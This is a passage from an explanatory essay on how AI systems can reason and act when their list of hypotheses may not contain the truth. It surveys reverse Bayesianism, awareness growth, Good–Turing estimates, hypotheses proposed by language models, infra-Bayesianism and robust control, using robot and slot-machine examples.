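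| What the owner wants | Before the suggestion | Quiet gets 0.2 now | Quiet gets a prior of 0.2, then the old evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Care | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Quiet | Not considered | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Care remains nine times as probable as speed in every column, apart from rounding, so both methods satisfy the rule. But care is still much more probable than the other hypotheses under the first method, while quiet becomes the most probable under the second.

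Wenmackers and Romeijn want old evidence to count when a new hypothesis is added. In their example, a food inspector gets five positive tests and then considers that the test strips might be contaminated. Even if she gives that hypothesis a prior of only 1%, its probability rises to about 98% once she takes the five results into account, so she can conclude that the strips are probably contaminated without ordering more food.

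### False newcomers

Counting old evidence towards a new hypothesis is risky because people can design the hypothesis to fit it. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) considers a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. After ten flips, someone proposes a hypothesis that predicts exactly those ten results. A typical run of ten has a probability of about 4% under the true hypothesis and 100% under the new one, so the new hypothesis needs a prior of only about one in 200 to reach a posterior of 10%. If it were instead designed to fit 50 flips, a prior of about one in 100 million would be enough.

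One such hypothesis does little lasting harm, because it will soon make a wrong prediction. But suppose someone adds a new one before every flip, and each predicts that the next flip will certainly be tails. If each gets a probability of 20% when it is added, the system's probability of tails will be at least 20% every time, when it should be 10%. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that all of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions can fail to converge to the truth in this way, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis. Convergence is guaranteed if the number of new hypotheses has a finite limit.

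Their own version sets aside a fixed reserve of prior probability, and the share for each new hypothesis must come from what is left of it. It also treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the system did, so old evidence neither raises nor lowers its probability. For the household robot, this gives the middle column of probabilities, with quiet at 0.2. It would take four more slowdowns for quiet to overtake care. But the food inspector would have to order more dishes, because her five positive tests would no longer count in favour of contaminated strips.

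A designer therefore has to choose between learning quickly from a good new idea and resisting a stream of bad ones. The choice probably depends on where the ideas come from. An owner who mentions a sleeping baby has independent knowledge, whereas a program that searches for any hypothesis that fits the data will produce many like the one about ten flips.

### When the old ratios should change

Even if a new idea is sound, keeping the old probability ratios can be a mistake. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives an example in which you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, and an affair now seems much less likely relative to an ordinary friendship.

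Suppose, for example, that you gave an affair a prior of 5% and friendship 95%, and thought that what you saw had a 50% chance of happening if they were having an affair and a 1% chance if they were just friends. The probability of an affair is then 72%. If you then think of a party, friends have a reason to meet in secret, so you raise the 1% to 10%, and the probability of an affair falls to 21%. Preserving the ratio of 72 to 28 would have been wrong, because the new idea changed the likelihood of an old hypothesis.

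Steele and Stefánsson give a similar example from physics. Before Einstein, physicists had opinions about whether the measured speed of light would depend on how fast the observer was moving. Special relativity was a new theory to them, and it changed their relative confidence in those older claims.

The same can happen when someone merely divides old possibilities more finely. For example, you might be wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy when it occurs to you that its language could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner has simple tastes and would choose a film with easy language. You associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

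A defender of reverse Bayesianism could argue that in each example you first become aware of the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens in the second step that you could have learned from. They accept that the rule may be right in the narrower settings its defenders had in mind, such as a list of mutually exclusive scientific theories.

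Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, uses two cases to show that the old probabilities alone don't determine the correct change. In the first, you are staying in a flat and hear someone singing in the shower. You know of two residents, the landlord and a tenant called Bob, and think each is equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion 0.5 each. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Suppose the new possibility gets 0.2 in both cases. The landlord and Bob plausibly drop to 0.4 each, whereas heads stays at 0.5 because the coin is fair, and the lion drops to 0.3.

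| Case | Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Shower | Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Shower | Another tenant | Not considered | 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin | Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Coin | Tails with Stonehenge | Not considered | 0.2 |

In the shower case, the landlord and Bob should stay equally likely, so the chance that the singer is a tenant rises to 0.6. In the coin case, heads and tails should stay equally likely, so the whole 0.2 has to come from the lion. The two cases have the same initial probabilities and the same logical relations between the possibilities, so no rule that uses only this information can get both right.

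Mahtani's explanation is that you already had an unconscious attitude to the new possibility. Another tenant would hardly surprise you if you had never visited the flat before, but would astonish you if Bob and the landlord were close friends whose home you knew well. A robot with a fixed list of hypotheses has no such dispositions, but a language model may have something like them, since it can estimate the probability of a claim it has never brought up itself.

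Philosophers disagree about what to conclude. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) argues that we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can state a rule for how beliefs should change. In the coin example, we would presumably have to settle that Stonehenge is a kind of tails before assigning any probabilities. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls and argues that ordinary Bayesianism can handle these cases, because becoming aware of something means learning to distinguish possibilities that one previously lumped together.

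Suppose a guardrail's records show no harm from some kind of action, so it rates the action as probably safe. If someone then points out that the records could be edited, clean records become weaker evidence of safety. Keeping the old ratio between the probabilities of "safe" and "dangerous" would leave the guardrail too confident that the action is safe.

### Models that leave room for more

Some statistical models can add possibilities without human help. *Bayesian nonparametric* models have no fixed number of categories, so more can appear as data arrive. The standard example is the *Chinese restaurant process*, in which customers enter one at a time and sit at a table. Each table is a category, and popular tables attract more customers. After n observations, the next one belongs to an existing category with k members, or to a new one, with these probabilities:

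P(existing category) = k / (n + α)

P(new category) = α / (n + α)

The concentration α controls how readily new categories appear. With α at 1, the 100th observation has a 1% chance of starting a new category, and the first 99 fall into about five categories on average.

Suppose the household robot uses this process to group the occasions on which its owner slows it down, and records the time and room for each. It might discover a group that nobody had told it to look for, evenings in the hallway, which would be useful because the baby usually sleeps then. But the designer defined a group as a region of times and rooms, so the robot has no category for "the baby is asleep" and will make noise when the baby naps at noon. Related models can add an unlimited number of hidden features instead of categories, but the designer still specifies what a feature can be and how it affects the data.

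*Open-universe* models do something similar for objects. In BLOG, a modelling language that Brian Milch and colleagues introduced in 2005, a program can represent uncertainty about how many objects exist and which observations come from the same one. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to one, two or three people living in a house, and assumes that each of them is equally likely to make any given visit to the kitchen. If the same person makes the first four visits, the likelihoods are 1, 1/8 and 1/27, and the probability that only one person lives there rises from 33% to 86%. The prior can also set no upper limit on the number of people.

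The programmer has to declare in advance that there are people and what properties they have. The robot could infer that a fourth person lives in the house, but it can't infer that this person is asleep if the program has no property for being asleep. Both types of model allow new instances of kinds that a designer chose, but neither can introduce a new kind of concept.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

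A system can estimate how often it will meet something new without knowing what the new thing will be. I. J. Good, who also proved the theorem about free information, published a method in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing. The *Good–Turing* estimate uses the number of *singletons*, the kinds of thing that have appeared exactly once:

probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ singletons / observations

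If a delivery robot has logged 1,000 incidents and 30 of them were the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 3%. This is because each of those 30 incidents, and none of the others, would have been of a new kind if it had come after the other 999.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new category depends on how varied past incidents have been. It is zero after 1,000 identical incidents and 100% after 1,000 that were all different, whereas the Chinese restaurant process with a fixed α gives the same chance in both cases.

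However, it estimates only how often new kinds of incident will appear, not how much damage they will do. Suppose the unseen kinds cost €1 per incident. A 3% chance of one then adds 3 cents to the expected cost of the next incident. If one in a thousand of them instead costs €10 million, the same 3% chance adds about €300. The log is the same in both cases because it contains none of the unseen incidents.

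Like a predictive check, the method can't cover winter hazards if the log comes only from the summer. The robot also has to recognise new kinds of incident. If it files every slowdown under "speed" or "care", it will never record a singleton, and the estimate will be zero no matter how many slowdowns are really about the baby.

### Learning new variables from an expert

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that can add new concepts supplied by a human-like expert. In its example, a farmer has learned which seeds and fertiliser to use for barley. One year the crop is deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The farmer had no concept of the fungus and didn't know that fungicide could be applied. More years of planting barley would probably not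 have revealed either.

The agent represents its problem as a network of variables with probabilities for how they affect one another, along with the actions it can take and the rewards it can expect. At first, some of the true variables are missing. The agent learns by acting and by exchanging messages with the expert, who may mention a variable that isn't in the network. The agent then adds it and can ask what it affects. The agent can't observe a new variable's past values, just as the farmer can't find out how much fungus there was in earlier years.

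In the main experiments, the true problems had 21 variables, and the agent received 3,000 pieces of evidence. Innes and colleagues ran each version 100 times and measured *policy error*, which is lower when the agent's choices are closer to the best ones. They reported the problems on which their agent did best and worst.

| Agent | Error on the best problem | Error on the worst problem |
|---|---|---|
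| Never adds variables | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Adds variables but discards what it had learned about how the old ones are connected | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Adds variables and keeps what it had learned | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Knows all the variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Keeping old conclusions when a new variable arrived cut the error by more than half on the problem where it helped most and by about a third where it helped least. This gives some practical support to the idea behind reverse Bayesianism, though the counterexamples show that it can't be a universal rule. An agent that started with every variable got the best results but often took three to eight times as long to run.

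The agent also gave up a chance to act each time it received advice. On the best problem, an expert who stepped in more readily reduced the agent's total reward from about 70,000 to 49,000. Even with the more patient expert, the agent earned less than 1% more total reward than one that never added variables, although it made much better final choices.

In the barley problem, the agent came close to the best policy. In one run it never learned about weeds or infestations, but it made up for not knowing about infestations by linking the number of insects directly to the yield. This worked because both missing variables affected the reward only through variables the agent knew about.

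The designer chose the agent's first hypothesis space, and the expert supplied everything added to it. Innes and colleagues assume that the expert knows the whole true problem and always gives sincere, competent and relevant advice. An owner who knows about the baby could be this expert for the household robot, but nobody could be the expert for a hazard that no person has thought of.

### Language models that propose hypotheses

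A language model can suggest hypotheses far more cheaply than an expert, on almost any subject. AutoToM and similar systems already combine such suggestions with Bayes' rule. The general method is as follows:

1. Show the language model the evidence and ask for explanations, usually several times.
2. Merge duplicates, so that an idea doesn't gain weight just because the model repeats it.
3. Estimate how probable each explanation makes the evidence, either by turning it into a program or by asking a language model.
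4. Multiply by a prior, which may also come from a language model, and divide by the total over all the proposals.

The language model, together with whoever wrote the prompt, therefore chooses the hypothesis space, and any explanation it fails to suggest gets no probability.

Generating more proposals helps if the model has some chance of suggesting the right one. If it suggests quiet in 5% of independent attempts, 20 attempts will all miss it 36% of the time, and 100 attempts 0.6% of the time. If nothing in the prompt points to a baby, the chance per attempt may be so low that no practical number of attempts would be enough.

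The Good–Turing method can show when to stop asking a language model for new hypotheses. If 200 proposals include ten ideas that came up only once, the chance that the next proposal is new is about 5%. But this estimate covers only what the model would still suggest, and the true hypothesis may not be among those ideas. If the model keeps repeating the same five ideas, the estimate is zero, so the list can look complete when it isn't. The Explainer in the design for Scientist AI could miss hazards in the same way.

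AutoDiscovery, a 2025 system for open-ended scientific research, tries to direct its search towards findings that a language model didn't expect. The model proposes hypotheses, and the system measures how far the model's belief in each one shifts when it sees the evidence. The system rewards large shifts and uses those rewards to choose what to test next. The original version measured shifts from fixed starting beliefs, so a finding could count as surprising even if earlier results had already made it likely. When researchers updated the model's beliefs with earlier findings, 37.5% of the surprises were spurious. Changing the search to avoid such cases and seek more varied hypotheses increased the total surprise, measured against the updated beliefs, by about 31% on average across five fields.

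Surprise of this kind can reveal that the model gave a hypothesis the wrong probability, but only once the model has proposed that hypothesis. Language models may also propose hypotheses that fit the evidence too closely, because they have usually seen the evidence before proposing them. They can produce such hypotheses much faster than people can, which makes the endless stream of new, false hypotheses in Sterkenburg and de Heide's proof a more realistic concern.

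Researchers can measure how often a language model misses the right hypothesis only in tests where they already know that hypothesis. For example, a test for household robots can include a sleeping baby only if someone has thought of that case.

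## Acting without assuming that the truth is included

A system can only add a hypothesis once someone or something has thought of it. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of how to make good decisions before that happens. Each hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, and the system plans for the worst case in the part left open.

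### Sets of probabilities

The theory builds on credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. For example, a credal set can represent the beliefs of someone who thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 45% but has no view about which value in that range is more likely. Credal sets are normally convex, which means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes that models of this type have a long history. Economists call uncertainty without known odds *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921.

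With a credal set, an action has a range of expected values instead of one. The *maximin* rule chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest:

worst-case value of an action = minimum, over distributions P in the set, of its expected value under P

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays a point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, possibly an adversary, resets both probabilities before every pull. The maximin rule picks the second machine because it guarantees an average of 0.4 points per pull, compared with 0.3 for the first. A Bayesian has to choose a prior, and some priors favour the first machine, though a uniform one favours the second. The maximin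 agent stays with the second machine even if the first keeps paying more, because past payouts can't be used to predict what the mechanism will do next.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy used an endless sequence of bits to explain partial hypotheses. Suppose every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern that no program can compute. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of *all* distributions under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0. The true sequence is consistent with this hypothesis whatever the odd-numbered bits are. A single distribution has to assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits too. Even giving each one an independent 50% chance of being 0 implies that about half of them will be 0.

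The agent has an ordinary prior over these sets, and more than one of them can be true. Kosoy contrasts this with Bayesian agents, which she says have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because they can only use hypotheses they can compute.

A Bayesian can sometimes learn part of a pattern even if its hypothesis space doesn't include the whole truth. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) cites a 2011 proof that Solomonoff's method learns to predict the even-numbered bits in this example, even if the others are uncomputable. Matolcsi lists as an open question whether the method also succeeds when the even-numbered bits are random with a fixed probability.

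The delivery robot could have used a partial hypothesis, such as one that puts the chance of injury on ice between 0.4 and 0.6 but doesn't specify whether customers are at home. The truth is consistent with this hypothesis, and data about customers can't count against it. The pessimistic guardrail also took a worst case, but it did so over theories that each described everything, and its guarantee required one of them to be completely right.

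Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that realizability is unrealistic because an agent can't include a hypothesis more complex than itself. A commenter objected that a learner can sometimes identify a rule it could never compute. For example, suppose the rule gives the size of either the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another or the largest group with no connections between them. Both sizes are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell which rule it faces by asking about a network of ten points that are all connected, for which the first rule gives ten and the second gives one. The reply was that such cases exist but are contrived, and that there is probably no hypothesis space that can be written down, can feasibly be learned and is certain to include an exact description of the universe.

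### A bet against a predictor

Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. Bob, a Bayesian, considers two unrelated yes-or-no questions and thinks the answer to each has a 50% chance of being yes. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which question to ask him. Bob can answer or decline. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, so he expects to gain five cents on average and always answers.

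But Omega knows both the true answers and what Bob would say, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. If Bob would answer yes to both, these are the results:

| True answers | Question Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | Either | +$1.10 |
| Yes to the first, no to the second | Second | −$1 |
| No to the first, yes to the second | First | −$1 |
| No to both | Either | −$1 |

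Each row has a probability of one quarter, so Bob's average result per round is:

0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

Bob loses because he assumes that his answer doesn't influence the true one. This is correct for each question taken separately. But Omega chooses the question based on what Bob would say, so his answer is correlated with the truth about *the question he hears*. If Bob's hypotheses allowed for this correlation, he could decline too. Gelb argues that he would then have to believe in an odd causal structure, in which his answer appears to change the facts.

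Bob could also toss a coin after hearing the question. If Omega couldn't foresee the toss, he would be right half the time and earn his five cents. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy's post setting out the theory, doesn't allow the coin toss, because an agent may have no source of randomness that the rest of the world can't read or influence.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also gives each question a 50% chance of being a yes, but her credal set leaves open how Omega chooses. For any way of betting, the set includes a distribution under which she loses money on average. Declining is worth zero under every distribution in the set, so she declines. If Omega chose the question by tossing a coin, declining would cost her five cents a round.

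### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent can't simply apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in a credal set, because it may then abandon a plan that it was right to make. The 2020 post gives an example with a fair coin. You see how it lands, say "heads" or "tails", and receive a reward. You don't know which of two worlds you are in, and have no probabilities for them:

- **World 1:** you get 1 point for naming the side that came up and nothing otherwise.
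- **World 2:** if the coin lands tails, you get half a point whatever you say. If it lands heads, you get 1 point for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads".

If you can't randomise, the best plan is always to say "tails". It is worth 0.5 in world 1 and 0.75 in world 2, so its worst case is 0.5. Now suppose the coin lands heads. If you consider only what can still happen, the two answers look equally good:

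| What you say after heads | Reward in world 1 | Reward in world 2 | Worst case | Worst case, counting what tails would have brought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column includes the value of the branch that didn't happen, which was 0.5 in world 1 and 0.25 in world 2. With that included, you keep to the plan.

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses keep track of this value. Each member of the set has a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and gives a course of action this value:

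value = λ × expected reward under μ + b

When an observation rules out a branch, the agent lowers λ to reflect the probability of what remains and adds the expected reward from the lost branch to b. It then rescales the whole set. If the set has only one member, this update reduces to Bayes' rule. Because b depends on the reward function, an infra-Bayesian agent's updated beliefs depend on its goals, unlike an ordinary posterior.

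### What the regret bounds guarantee

The main theorems limit an agent's *regret*. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define it for a hypothesis and T rounds as:

regret = T × best worst-case reward per round − total expected reward received

An agent's regret is the most it can fall short of the payoff that the true hypothesis guarantees, across all environments consistent with that hypothesis, including ones that react to the agent's past behaviour. Suppose an agent can either pass or bet on each bit of a sequence, winning or losing one point per bet. If the true hypothesis is that the even-numbered bits are 0, an agent that knew this could guarantee an average of half a point per bit by betting on those bits and passing on the others. An agent with low regret earns nearly that much, even though it has to learn which hypothesis is true.

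For two families of problems, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. If several hypotheses are true, the bound holds for the one with the highest guaranteed reward. An agent with low regret therefore does better than a pure pessimist when the environment is more favorable than the worst case and one of the agent's hypotheses describes how.

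*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction with hypotheses that allow several outcomes for each case. The learner can also predict several outcomes at once. Depending on the hypothesis space, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is roughly constant, roughly the square root of N, or N. In the last case, the learner never improves. An appendix to *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) includes a version in which the hypothesis space can grow over time.

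These guarantees leave two problems for AI safety. First, Appel and Kosoy assume that the agent knows the reward function, but the household robot's difficulty was that it didn't know what its owner wanted. Second, regret bounds allow early mistakes, and some mistakes are permanent. Matolcsi imagines two possible worlds. In one, a particular first move leads to the best outcome forever and the alternative leads to the worst. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. No policy has low regret in both worlds. He calls such traps a serious open problem for both classical and infra-Bayesian learning theory.

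### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on a pair of slot machines. One machine gave a point 70% of the time and the other 30%, but the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, but not in "safe" ones, the better machine also had a small chance of taking away 1,000 points. The reported regrets imply that this chance was 1% per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which machine gave points more often, but it assigned no probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents shown here always chose the action with the highest expected value.

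| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched the well-informed Bayesian and did far better than the misinformed one. In mostly safe worlds, its caution lost it many points. Each pull of the worse machine there earns 0.4 fewer points on average than a pull of the other, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled the worse machine 99 times. The other machine is worth using if the chance of a risky world is below about 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to a risky world, so it avoids that machine whether or not the chance is below 4%.

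The experiment doesn't test what happens when the truth is missing from the hypothesis space. Even the misinformed Bayesian gave risky worlds a 1% prior, and the infra-Bayesian agent's set included both kinds of world. Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent's regret grows in proportion to time, so it doesn't meet the square-root bounds.

### Too much caution, and sometimes too little

Infra-Bayesianism takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages over hypotheses using the prior. This lets an agent choose between actions even though the worst case for almost any of them is a meteor strike. If the agent gives 5% to the hypothesis that anything at all could happen, that hypothesis lowers every action's score by the same amount, so the other 95% determines the choice. The agent can also learn a hypothesis that limits how often meteors strike. But as in the slot machine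 example, it can still be very cautious about a danger that it has good reason to think is rare.

Matolcsi raises the opposite worry with the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and that expects the worst from everything it can't model. If the rain then stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, none of its hypotheses explains this, because no adversary would be so generous just to trick it into touching the stove. The regret bound covers only environments consistent with a hypothesis, so it no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid the stove.

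A commenter on the post argued that any learner has to explore. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already learned about the stove, and that the guarantee should still hold in good weather. In a further reply, a commenter accepted that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis implied a benefit. Finding a stronger requirement that would rule out such behaviour proved difficult in the same discussion, partly because two hypotheses can both be true while no single policy is best for both.

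The agent is safer if its partial hypotheses explain most of the good things that happen. Suppose bad events lose the agent 1 point each and occur at every step whose number isn't divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25, which is about 61% of steps. The agent might have a hypothesis that rules out bad events only at multiples of 4 or 9, so the worst case is a bad event at 67% of steps. If the agent had a habit of making a further one-point mistake whenever it saw the true pattern, an adversary would choose that pattern, giving up bad events at 6% of steps to exploit the habit. The habit would therefore cause high regret under the hypothesis, so an agent with low regret can't have it. Matolcsi concludes that useful guarantees probably need a very broad collection of detailed hypotheses, but he has no clear idea how broad.

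### Someone still chooses the sets

Infra-Bayesianism replaces realizability with a weaker assumption, that the truth is consistent with at least one hypothesis. A designer can ensure this by including the hypothesis that anything can happen, but that hypothesis guarantees only what the agent could achieve no matter what the environment does. Narrower hypotheses give stronger guarantees, but they can be false. For example, if the second slot machine's true probability were 0.1, the guarantee of 0.4 would fail.

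A credal set can leave out the truth as completely as a single prior can. If the household robot considers every split of probability between the owner wanting speed and the owner wanting care, then the owner wanting quiet has probability zero in every distribution in the set, and updating never changes that. To avoid this, the designer would have to leave part of the owner's wishes unspecified, which requires suspecting that the list of possible wishes is incomplete.

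Computation also limits the choice of sets. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient, and *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which proved an earlier square-root bound, left efficient implementation open. Aryal and colleagues reduce computation by storing only the corner points of each set, but their agent handles only small problems. The method in *Stringological sequence prediction II* runs in time polynomial in the number of hypotheses, if the system can quickly check which outcomes each one allows. That is practical for a thousand hypotheses, but not when every program of up to 100 bits is a hypothesis.

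Economists have a simpler way to choose a set. *Robustness* (2008), by Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, adapts methods from *robust control*, a branch of engineering, for decision-makers such as central banks that doubt their own models. The decision-maker starts with a reference model, considers every model within a chosen distance of it, usually measured by KL divergence, and picks the policy with the best worst case across those models. Nobody has to list the alternatives, so the set can include a true model that nobody has thought of.

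But someone has to choose the distance. Suppose the delivery robot's reference model is theory A, which puts the risk of injury at 1% on an icy delivery, when the true risk is 50%. The distance determines the highest risk the robot will consider:

| Largest KL divergence allowed | Highest risk considered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1.61 | 50% |

The robot is protected only if the designer allows a divergence of at least 1.61, but the designer can't work out that threshold from theory A. Hansen and Sargent suggest including models that are hard to distinguish from the reference model using the available data. A robot that has worked only in summer has no data from ice, so models with any level of risk on ice would pass this test. The robot would then refuse all icy deliveries until its designer set a limit on other grounds.

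Appel and Kosoy point out that most work on learning with such models also assumes that the agent trains on the reference model itself, for instance in an accurate simulation. In their approach, the agent learns from the real world, and its hypotheses can be convex sets of any shape. A designer can therefore be precise about customers and vague about ice, but has to decide what to be vague about.
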